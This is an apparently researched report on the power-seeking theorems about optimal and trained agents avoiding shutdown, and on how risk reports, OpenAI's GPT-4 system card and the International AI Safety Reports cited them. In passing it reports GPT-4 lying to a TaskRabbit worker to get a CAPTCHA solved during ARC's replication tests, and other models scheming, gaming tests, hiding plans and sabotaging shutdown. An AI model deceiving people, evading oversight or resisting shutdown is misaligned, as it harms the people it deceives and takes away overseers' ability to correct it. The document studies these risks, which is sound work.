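# How power-seeking theorems have been used and reassessed in the case for AI risk

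## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and where do they enter the argument for AI risk?

The power-seeking theorems are a small group of mathematical results about decision-making. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and several other researchers proved them between 2019 and 2023. The theorems make precise part of an old worry about artificial intelligence, that staying switched on, gathering resources and resisting interference would help a capable machine achieve almost any goal. They show that for most goals of a certain formal kind, in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, the best course of action keeps options open and avoids shutdown. People who fear that advanced AI could take control from humanity have cited the results in support, though Turner later doubted that they matter much for AI safety.

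The informal claim predates the theorems. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro conjectured that very intelligent goal-directed systems might have reason to gain a great deal of power, because power would help them reach their goals. In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The standard examples of such aims are survival and acquiring resources. The best-known illustration is Marvin Minsky's, in which a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis might rationally turn the whole planet, including its people, into computing hardware.

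Critics replied that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human drives onto them. They argued that people seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that a program without that history would lack the instinct. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador made this argument in 2019, and Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell have voiced similar doubts. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to answer the critics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they first circulated in 2019 and published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Their model consists only of states, arrows between states, and numbers, so it has no instincts. If a tendency to keep options open appears even there, projection can't be the whole explanation.

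### Goals as lists of numbers

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision problem as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and rules, which may involve chance, for where each action leads. In Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen at one moment and an action is a push of the joystick. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state.

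Any assignment of numbers to states counts as a goal, whether or not a person would recognise a purpose in it. An earlier formal treatment, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, had assumed that an agent's goals depend on "resources", which makes it rather unsurprising that the agent goes after them. Turner dropped that assumption, as he explains in a companion post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

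Rewards arrive over time, and the usual way to add them up is with a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 1/2 the next turn's reward counts half and the one after that a quarter. When γ is close to 1, the distant future dominates the sum, and the agent can be called farsighted. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible discounted total for a given reward function, and V*(s, γ) is that total starting from state s. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as their formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents".

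### Candy now, or wait

Turner's post works through a toy case in which an agent at a start state has two moves. It can move to candy, where it stays forever and collects candy's reward at every step. Or it can move to a state called "wait", and from there to either chocolate or a hug, where it also stays forever.

Put rewards of 3, 2 and 1 on the three final states, in every possible order, and 0 on "wait".

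| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move for a farsighted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | wait |

Taking candy earns a discounted total of γc/(1−γ), where c is candy's reward. Waiting earns γ²m/(1−γ), where m is the larger of the other two final rewards and the extra factor of γ reflects arriving one step later. Waiting is therefore better whenever γm is greater than c, which for any γ above 2/3 happens in four of the six arrangements. Waiting is better more often because it leads to two of the three final states, not because any arrangement rewards waiting itself.

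The six rows are a simplified example of an orbit, which is the set of all versions of a reward function produced by reassigning its rewards among the states. A full orbit also shuffles the rewards of "start" and "wait". With five different rewards, it has 120 members, and an agent with γ close enough to 1 waits in 80 of them, again two-thirds.

So far this only counts goals. Turner's second ingredient is a measure of how much a state allows an agent to do, which he writes in capitals as POWER to keep it apart from the everyday word. The idea behind it is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, a view with some standing in philosophy. The measure therefore averages the best achievable result over many possible reward functions:

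POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. At candy the agent has only one future, with an average reward of 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. At "wait" it can take the better of two draws. The expected maximum of n such draws is n/(n+1), so POWER there is 2/3. An action seeks POWER relative to another action if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER, so moving to "wait" seeks POWER relative to taking candy. POWER at the start state depends on how patient the agent is. It is 2/3 when γ is near 0, because the agent is in effect choosing between candy and "wait", and rises to 3/4 as γ nears 1, because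 the agent is then choosing among three final states.

After waiting, the agent picks chocolate or the hug, and its POWER drops back to 1/2, so it doesn't hoard power. Turner compares agents of this kind to consumers, who earn money to spend it at some point.

### The general result

What the 2021 paper adds to the toy case is a condition that one can check in other environments. Take a policy and record how often, in discounted terms, it visits each state from s onwards. Let F(s, a) be the set of all such records for policies that begin with action a, and F(s, b) the same for action b. Now suppose that some relabelling of the states, one that only swaps them in pairs, turns every record in F(s, b) into a record in F(s, a). The futures open after a then contain a relabelled copy of the futures open after b. Writing φ for the relabelling:

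if φ · F(s, b) ⊆ F(s, a), then a ≥most b

The symbol ≥most means that the orbit of any reward function has at least as many members for which *a* is optimal and *b* isn't as members for which *b* is optimal and *a* isn't. This inequality holds at every discount rate, given a mild side condition that rules out reaching the same states by some third route. Under a similarly mild condition, *a* also leads to at least as much POWER as *b* for most reward functions.

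The proof takes any reward function for which b strictly wins and applies the relabelling to it. This moves the rewards that made b attractive to the matching futures reachable through a, so a strictly wins. Relabelling never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every member of the orbit that favours b has its own partner that favours a, and at least as many members favour a as favour b. Turner and colleagues describe this count as a vote among the members of the orbit. The proof guarantees only that a at least ties the vote, though the guarantee becomes strict for some orbits when a offers something useful for which b has no counterpart.

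This version does not cover the candy game, because waiting takes an extra step and no relabelling can turn a one-step route to candy into a two-step route to chocolate. Another theorem covers such cases for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. A delay does not lower this average, so all that matters is the state or cycle in which the agent ends up. If the larger of two sets of these final states and cycles contains a relabelled copy of the smaller, then for most reward functions in every orbit, the optimal policy ends up in the larger set.

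Avoidance of shutdown follows as a special case. Shutdown can be modelled as a single terminal state, which no action leaves. If the agent can also reach at least two other states in which it could stay for ever, most reward functions make it optimal, on average reward, never to enter shutdown. The table above shows the smallest case if "candy" is relabelled "off". The share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown grows with the number of alternatives. If a thousand final states have rewards drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown has one chance in a thousand of being the best of them. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck at the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other endings, so most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

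The result is not true merely by definition, as a counterexample in an appendix to the paper shows. In a small environment, one move leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3. Every final outcome available from the second state is also available from the first. Yet when rewards are uniformly random, the move towards more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the other move is optimal for two-thirds. For most goals, going through the state with more options is a detour. POWER is an average, so large gains for a minority of goals can raise it, whereas the comparison between moves counts only how many goals favour each one. The layout of the environment also matters. Turner remarks that driving to the airport is the sensible first step towards most destinations on Earth, but not for somebody with a private jet that can go anywhere.

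### Dropping optimality, adding training

Optimal policies are rarely found outside small toy problems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a much weaker property, retargetability, which means that changing some parameter of a decision procedure, such as its goal, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose that every parameter setting that yields outcome set A has n rearrangements that yield B instead, and that all of these rearranged settings are distinct. Then in every orbit (the set of all rearrangements of a given setting), at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In a Pac-Man with three endings (death, a cherry, an apple), each utility function that ranks death first has two variants that rank a fruit first, so n is 2. The agent doesn't have to maximise anything. A procedure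 that picks one of the three endings at random also meets the condition, though one that picks death regardless of its parameter doesn't. Turner and Tadepalli also considered Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves that room under any reward setting that they considered, so changing between those settings can't retarget it to the rooms beyond. They expected algorithms that explore better to be more retargetable, and speculated that the same would be true of more capable training methods in general.

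Training does not pick goals at random from all possible goals, however, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) takes this into account. It defines a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's actions during training were optimal. In the game CoinRun, training always placed the coin at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The paper then considers a trained agent in a new state from which it can reach none of the states it saw in training, and where one of its actions is shutdown. The rewards of unseen states did not affect training, so swapping them produces another goal in the set. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, shutdown's reward can be swapped with that of a state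 the agent can revisit repeatedly. At a high enough discount rate, the repeated visits then outweigh a single visit to shutdown. If there are n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for n/(n+1) of the goals in the set: half for n = 1, 99% for n = 99. The result assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, that states and actions are finite in number, that rewards are never negative (so a longer life never accumulates losses), that the discount rate γ is high, and that the new situation is entirely cut off from the old ones. This report later considers how well these assumptions fit real training.

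Turner and colleagues end their paper by warning that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, so their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." Turner and Tadepalli likewise say they have not proved that anyone will build such agents. They list cases to which their theory either doesn't apply or gives no cause for concern: an AI that shares human interests, a decision procedure that nobody can retarget, and one that can be retargeted only between immediate actions and not between final outcomes. In an early footnote, they make a larger concession, that they use "reward function" loosely, as though it described what a trained agent is after. In training, reward adjusts the network and so shapes how it behaves in new situations, but nothing ensures that the network will aim at reward.

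The papers also make bolder claims alongside their disclaimers. In their discussion section, Turner and colleagues infer that agents with optimal policies for average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if physically able to. Turner and Tadepalli end by suggesting that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that tend to seek power over the world.

### The argument the theorems were to support

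*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), by a philosopher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the fullest statement of the case for AI risk to which such results might contribute. It divides the case into six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems have *advanced* abilities in areas that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out *plans* in pursuit of objectives; and they are *strategically* aware, meaning that they model reasonably well the effects of gaining power over people. The last column of the table gives the probabilities that readers usually quote from the report's closing section.

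| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that are still superficially attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (say, over a trillion dollars of damage) | 65% |
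| This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good that future could realistically be. The six figures multiply to 0.051, which matches the overall estimate of about 5% in Carlsmith's abstract. He called the estimate highly unstable and subjective, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

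The theorems bear on the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith uses his own version of instrumental convergence to get from a system with flawed objectives to one that grabs power. He argues that if a strategically aware planner misbehaves in pursuit of flawed objectives, we should expect by default that it would also seek power in unintended ways. In a 2022 talk, he said more simply that misaligned behaviour on some inputs strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking on those inputs too. His informal reason is that power is useful for reaching objectives almost by definition. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term, and that term is close to what the mathematics covers. In a footnote, he cites the 2019 version of Turner's paper as a formal version of a similar argument.

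Carlsmith gives the power-seeking theorems a footnote, which is about the right amount of space for them in his argument. He writes that he aims to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization", and theorems about optimal policies are about maximisers. He also says that instrumental convergence, as he states it, is an empirical claim. His example is an AI that runs an electricity grid and schemes to supply only one of two towns, but never considers plans that involve taking power. Such a system is possible in principle, and training might turn out to produce systems like it. He names instrumental convergence as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. His argument would be much the same without the footnote, because it rests on the observation that resources help with nearly everything.

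Other writers have relied more heavily on the theorems. The 2021 theorem does not by itself justify raising the 40% that Carlsmith gives his third premise, although a proof that most goals favour power may seem to. Doubling that 40% would double his final estimate to about 10%. Getting from the theorem to any premise on his list takes three further inferences, none of which it proves.

**From optimal policies to trained agents.** The 2021 theorem concerns optimal policies, whereas a trained agent's behaviour comes from a learning process that leaves shortcuts and blind spots. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over, since the field works to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones, but they did not prove this. One of their appendices shows how large the gap can be. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, so the standard form of POWER counts the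 jackpot among your options, even though no real buyer can find that policy. They propose a variant of POWER that counts only what the agent knows how to do, which can change which action is power-seeking. The 2022 and 2023 papers both try to narrow the gap by replacing the assumption of optimality with another one. The first relies on retargetability, and the second on a goal that training leaves in place.

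**From "most goals" to "probably".** In the theorems, "most" refers to a count over the members of an orbit, each with equal weight, but nobody builds AI systems by drawing from an orbit. If a designer always puts the 3 on candy, the agent takes candy every time, and the other four rows of the table have no effect. Someone who makes a counting argument ignores this and infers that training will probably produce a system with some property because more possible systems have it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others in practice. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which the count leaves out. They also say that goals without bad incentives may still be hard to specify, which is a fair point, but one about engineering. Turner was less guarded the following year. In the abstract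 of his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), he went in a single sentence from the premise that most agent goals conflict with human ones to the conclusion that an agent "would very probably resist correction". In the introduction, he used the same reasoning to answer people who propose simply turning a misbehaving AI off.

**From keeping options to disempowering people.** When the agent in the candy game waits, nobody loses anything. The model contains only one agent and its surroundings, so POWER measures what that agent could do, not what anyone else loses. Turner and colleagues conjectured that farsighted optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. Writers on AI risk usually treat power-seeking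 and disempowerment as separate claims. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses under separate headings the claims that many goals give reasons to seek power and that misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own list, also separates the two. Avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man and overpowering a government both keep options open, but a theorem that covers the first doesn't show how likely the second is. How much power an agent could gain may matter a good deal. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, in which case instrumental convergence predicts nothing about its choice, but the prediction is more likely to be informative where an agent could gain absolute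 or nearly absolute power.

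## How have risk reports, AI companies and governments cited the theorems?

Carlsmith cited a version of the first paper on the power-seeking theorems in his 2021 report. OpenAI cited all three papers in March 2023, and an international team of researchers did the same in a report for governments in May 2024. A citation alone shows only that a writer found a paper relevant. We learn more by comparing the wording of a claim with what the cited paper proved, and by asking how much of the document's argument would hold without the citation.

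Carlsmith's argument would be almost unchanged without the theorem, since he used it only in a footnote. In his 2022 talk, his standard of safety required only that a system never seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually receives, however it might behave on others. A count over all possible reward functions, like those in the theorems, can't settle whether a system meets that standard, because people choose how to train the system and where to use it.

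### OpenAI's system card for GPT-4

A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's risks and the tests it ran before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, discusses three risky behaviours that might emerge in more powerful models: making and acting on long-term plans, accruing power and resources, and acting in increasingly "agentic" ways. Citing Omohundro and Bostrom, OpenAI claims that the best plans for most possible objectives include some power-seeking, because power helps with the objective and protects it from interference. OpenAI then cites the theorems, writing that "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents", with references to Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramar. OpenAI dates the last of these to March 2023 and lists Kramar under an online handle, "janos".

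None of the three papers proves OpenAI's whole sentence. "Optimal" comes from the 2021 paper, which covers only optimal policies. "Many types of agents" fits the 2022 paper, but its agents needn't optimise anything. In Krakovna and Kramar's paper, "most" means most of the goals compatible with training, not most reward functions.

More seriously, the sentence also leaves out the environment. Without a condition like the 2021 theorem's symmetry requirement, the claim is false, as Turner had proved in his dissertation nine months before the card. He started from the small environment in which the move towards more POWER is usually a detour. Each state's reward there comes independently from the same distribution, so swapping the states leaves the overall distribution of rewards unchanged. That distribution is therefore the only member of its orbit, and a claim about most members of the orbit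 is a claim about it alone. Under this distribution, the POWER-seeking move is less likely to be optimal than the alternative. Turner concluded that actions which tend to seek POWER do not necessarily tend to be optimal.

Readers who know the papers can supply the missing condition, which many environments satisfy, including many in which shutdown is one of several possible final states. Other readers will probably take the sentence as a law about agents in general. They also won't learn from it that Turner and colleagues left extending their results from optimal policies to learned ones for future work and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

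"Power-seeking" also changes meaning within the passage. OpenAI introduces it as accruing power and resources. In the 2021 paper's sense, it may mean only avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man. OpenAI then describes testing for something narrower, a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, ran that test. OpenAI gave it early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it execute code, and gave it tasks such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the current one. In one task, the model had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.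 In its preliminary assessment, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown "in the wild". But ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the version OpenAI eventually released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

ARC measured what GPT-4 could do, whereas the theorems concern what a goal would favour. GPT-4 failed to replicate, but neither outcome would have been evidence for or against the theorems. The citation only gives a reason to care about the test.

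OpenAI's case for testing GPT-4 for power-seeking would be about as strong without the theorems, though it would lose the only support that looks like a proof. OpenAI also gives the informal argument from Omohundro and Bostrom, and notes in a footnote that a system can't achieve a goal if it does not survive long enough or lacks the necessary resources. It claims that existing models can already identify power-seeking as a useful strategy, and it cites Russell and Carlsmith on how high the stakes could be. OpenAI overstated the mathematics, but it concluded only that power-seeking was worth testing for, and did not claim that the theorems showed GPT-4 to be dangerous.

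AI companies published few papers specifically on power-seeking, even though OpenAI had described it as optimal for most reward functions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a literature review from September 2024, counts three papers on power-seeking tendencies. It describes three lines of work: explaining why power-seeking might emerge, measuring it, and developing techniques that reduce it. Its example of the first is *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which examines whether the older philosophical arguments apply to deep learning. Its example of the second is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores AI agents on harmful conduct in simulated environments. The count understates the effort because, as the review points out, any method that makes systems follow human intentions more closely might also reduce power-seeking.

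*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that some companies have promised to assess capabilities that could help a system to "undermine human control", in Google DeepMind's phrase, and that some discuss loss of control in their system cards. Such assessments continue what ARC did with GPT-4. They examine what a system can do, so a company can carry them out without taking a view on whether most goals favour power.

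### The International AI Safety Report, from 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report discusses the mathematics more fully. A large team of researchers, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes it for governments. The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, came out in May 2024. Its section on loss of control includes a paragraph on the mathematics. The main claim, in bold, is that mathematical findings suggest that future AI agents "may use strategies that hinder human control". In the same sentence, the report adds that it is unclear how well the findings apply to real systems.

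The paragraph by Bengio's team cites two overlapping groups of papers. Papers in the first group model idealised agents with goals and advanced planning abilities, many of which would hinder human attempts to interfere with them. This group includes *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), about a machine that a person may want to turn off. The team cites the second group, which includes all three power-seeking papers, for the claim that many such agents could tend to accumulate resources, interfere with oversight and avoid deactivation.

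Two objections follow immediately. The first is that most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can do a lot to influence which goals a system ends up with. The second is J. Dmitri Gallow's philosophical argument that pursuing a random goal does not imply all of the behaviours on the list. The first objection accurately describes Krakovna and Kramar, who assume a random draw. It fits the 2021 paper less well, because that paper only counts goals, but it is a sound warning against reading the count as a probability.

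Bengio's team cites Krakovna and Kramar's paper three times in the paragraph, first as one of the findings that agents may seek power, then as one of the papers that assume a random goal, and finally as the "one mathematical finding" that supports the worry under more realistic circumstances. All three descriptions are defensible, but a reader who doesn't check the reference numbers could easily think the last citation refers to a fourth result, free of the flaw the team has just described.

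The theorems matter more to the argument in the report by Bengio's team than in OpenAI's card. The section's only general argument that capable agents would resist control as a means to other ends depends on them. Its other support is that systems game their objectives, for example by agreeing with whatever a user believes; that there is economic pressure to hand decisions over to machines; that a few people have expressed interest in deliberately building uncontrolled agents; and that some systems have learned to deceive because deception was useful. The paragraph that cites the theorems also cites early test results, which Bengio's team says support the worry only weakly. Removing the theorems would not change the report's overall conclusion that experts broadly agree that the systems of the time posed no significant risk of loss of control, but strongly disagree about later ones.

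The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), reordered the section, which now starts with two questions: whether future systems will be capable of undermining human control, and whether they would use that capability. On the first, the report lists ten relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion and cyber attack, and describes tests of o1, then OpenAI's newest system. An outside research organisation had found that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing goals by evading human oversight.

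On the second question, the team begins with the causes of misalignment that researchers have observed. In one study, people with too little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, sometimes with invented quotations. The team cites the CoinRun agent as a system that learned the wrong lesson from correct feedback. It also considers whether a system might learn to behave well only when somebody is watching, but finds that the evidence so far gives little indication of how likely this is.

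The mathematics comes only after all this, in a paragraph that opens "Beyond empirical studies". The claim is now that "most possible ways to generalise from training inputs" would lead a sufficiently capable system with goals to undermine control or seek power. This matches Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. It summarises the literature better than OpenAI did, because it concerns goals that training could have produced rather than every reward function one could write down.

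The informal explanation that follows is less faithful to the theorem. Bengio's team explains that most goals are harder to achieve reliably under an overseer who could interfere, which gives the system a reason to evade the overseer. This argument is reasonable, but the power-seeking theorems don't include an overseer. An agent in these models would avoid a dead end unrelated to human control just as often as it avoids shutdown. The overseer argument resembles Bostrom's reasoning, and the theorem adds little to it.

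The team concludes that if training gives a capable system the "wrong goals", these will disproportionately lead it to undermine control. The team added the word "wrong". Krakovna and Kramar count every goal compatible with training, including the one the designers intended, and their proof does not exempt that goal. If the intended goal rewards some repeatable activity and gives shutdown no special value, the optimal policy may avoid shutdown too.

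The caveats are stronger than in 2024. Bengio's team states that the results do not directly imply that control-undermining behaviour is likely in practice, and that some of the key models "wrongly assume" that all ways of generalising from training are equally likely. It also raises a more basic objection, missing from the interim version. Nobody understands well what it means for a general-purpose AI model to have a "goal", and nobody can observe one directly. The team therefore looks to experiments to show whether the mathematics is informative at all.

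Even so, this edition uses the paragraph on mathematics to connect wrong goals in general with undermining control in particular. The argument needs that connection because poor feedback can explain why a system writes false summaries, but writing false summaries is not the same as resisting control. The connection would hold about as well without the theorems if the informal argument about overseers remained.

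The table sets out what happened to the theorems' main conditions in the three documents that lean on them.

| Condition or limit | OpenAI, March 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 | *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of agent? | "optimal", but also "many types of agents" | idealised, with goals and advanced planning | has goals and is "sufficiently capable" |
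| "Most" gives every version of a goal equal weight | "most", without comment | "many", with a warning about random goals | "most", with a warning that equal weighting is wrong |
| The environment must have a certain structure | missing | missing | missing |
| The agent can observe the full state | missing | missing | missing |
| The proofs do not settle what real systems will do | missing | present | present |

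All three documents leave out the structure of the environment, which the theorems depend on. This makes a result about certain decision problems sound like a result about agents. The assumption of full observability matters less, because the papers present it as a simplification that later work might remove.

Some paraphrases are less accurate than this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the earlier quest to teach apes language, describes power-seeking as a "conceptual concern". It argues that a model can best satisfy whatever objective it has by gathering power, even at people's expense, because this maximises return averaged over all possible reward functions. But each agent in the theorems maximises only its own reward function. The average is roughly how Turner defines POWER, so read literally, the explanation is circular, because it claims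 that agents should seek power because doing so gives them more power. It also covers whatever objective a model has, while the theorems concern only most goals. The mistake matters little to the rest of the paper, which moves straight on to experiments, such as tests of whether models sabotage their own shutdown.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio's team reported that capabilities that could undermine human control had improved in testing environments over the past year. Systems had become better at acting as agents and at automating AI research, which could speed up a loss of control. Experiments had also produced more evidence of deceptive capabilities. Some models could tell a test from real use, and some gamed tests of their performance and learned to hide their plans to do so.

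The team's list of evidence gaps also changed. In January 2025, it asked for more experiments, threat analysis and "more realistic mathematical models" of control-undermining behaviour. In its 2026 paragraph on evidence gaps, it asks for detailed threat models, better estimates of how capabilities and propensities will develop, and thresholds at which the risk would justify compulsory safeguards, but not for better mathematical models.

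Over the three editions, the evidence presented first changed from mathematics to tests. In 2024, Bengio's team led with mathematical findings and added a few weak empirical ones. In January 2025, it put the observations first and hoped they would check the mathematics, and in 2026 it measured the year's progress by experiments. I think the main reason is that there were more test results to report, since few agents were capable enough to test in 2024.

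The new evidence does not fully replace the old argument. A test showing that a model can recognise an evaluation is evidence about ability, while the theorems were supposed to help predict what a capable system would choose to do. When a model games a test, that is evidence about its tendencies, but only in that setting. In 2026, Bengio's team still found too little evidence to determine reliably whether current capabilities and propensities would scale up to a loss of control, which is close to the question the theorems had once seemed able to answer in advance.

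### Laws and policy debates

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the term "power-seeking", but its requirements do not depend on the theorems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code's definition of loss of control, which covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition lists eight possible sources of these risks, including "power-seeking behaviour", deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals. It makes no claim about how many possible goals would favour power-seeking, and the companies covered by the Code must assess and mitigate the risk whatever that number is.

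According to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier AI should identify, respond to and report. A developer can comply without a theory of why a system got out of control. The harder problem is deciding what counts as loss of control. The *Playbook* found that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offered enough support for a common, clear definition that people could act on widely. A theorem about POWER would not supply one, because POWER does not refer to a person who is meant to be in charge.

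*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, surveys the threat models behind the concern. They include Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably end in a loss of control, and a paper by Bengio and colleagues on the risks of general-purpose agents. On power-seeking, the review cites Carlsmith and summarises his case as an argument from first principles, which is the version of the argument that relied least on the theorems.

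Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives several examples of recent policy interest in AI risk: the international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, received for work on existential risk from AI, and Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. He argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the power-seeking theorems don't provide one. His examples are good evidence that politicians and donors were worried about an AI catastrophe, but they don't show that the theorems contributed to that worry. He doesn't claim that any of them relied on a theorem, and the worry is much older than the proofs.

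## How have the theorems been used to persuade researchers and the public?

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and co-author of the 2023 paper on trained agents, has described using a power-seeking theorem to persuade colleagues. In a forum comment to Turner, she wrote that she had often pointed DeepMind researchers to his paper when trying to explain convergent instrumental goals, especially those working on reinforcement learning, which trains systems with rewards. She said a formal NeurIPS paper was "a much better reference for that audience than Basic AI Drives", the 2008 essay in which Omohundro made the claim informally.

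Omohundro opens his essay by claiming that a chess-playing robot, unless its designers take special precautions, "will resist being turned off, will try to break into other machines" and will make copies of itself. He argues for this in prose, and an engineer who finds it far-fetched can dispute almost any step. Turner's paper uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), the framework in which reinforcement-learning researchers state their own problems. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its written assumptions. Because the paper was peer-reviewed, busy colleagues could also assume that somebody had checked the proofs.

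The paper works as the explanation Krakovna wanted. The candy game shows in a minute or two how an agent can avoid a dead end without any instinct for survival. She also thought the work was useful for convincing machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard, which would lay groundwork for an agreement not to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). The theorems are much less helpful for convincing researchers of this, because they count goals, while the difficulty of alignment depends on how well developers can steer a system towards the goals they want.

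### The 2021 dispute over outreach

In 2021, before NeurIPS accepted the paper, an early critic advised people not to use it for outreach, even if a major conference accepted it, and above all not to cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment. The critic reported spending more than 40 hours reading, discussing and thinking about the paper, which was then in its seventh version.

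The critic counted about 19 non-trivial definitions but found no simple description of the environments that the main claim covers, and no reason to care about those environments. Readers who can't tell which environments are covered are likely to rely on the title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which includes no conditions. The critic believed that one influential sceptic of AI-risk arguments had already mistaken an earlier version for a formalisation of the whole instrumental convergence thesis. In the critic's view, the paper dealt only with survival, which is one of several aims in that thesis. An earlier version had also claimed to prove that farsighted agents usually acquire resources, but by June 2021 the paper presented this as a conjecture.

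Turner replied that he either strongly disagreed with the critic's points or thought they were aimed at claims he had not made. He agreed that nobody should cite the paper as proof of a core alignment argument, but wrote that this advice had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different, and no longer needed repeating. He said he had already hedged his claims more carefully than most work he could recall, and didn't intend to hedge further unless someone found a specific oversight.

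The critic then described a car on a one-way street. We can picture five stopping places along it, the last representing shutdown. At each place the car can wait or drive on, but it can never go back. Waiting at the first place keeps all five options open. If rewards are uniformly random and the agent is farsighted, POWER is about 5/6 there and about 4/5 at the next place. Yet for four goals out of five, the best stopping place is beyond the first, so for most goals it is optimal to drive on and give up POWER.

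Turner answered, also correctly, that most goals (again four out of five) still favour stopping somewhere other than shutdown. He then pointed out that his result about final states requires the two sets being compared not to overlap. The example violates this condition because the car can reach every later stopping place whether or not it waits first. He had focused on survival because the condition holds automatically there, since a dead agent can't do what a living one does. He conceded that the paper did not state the general principle and that this needed fixing.

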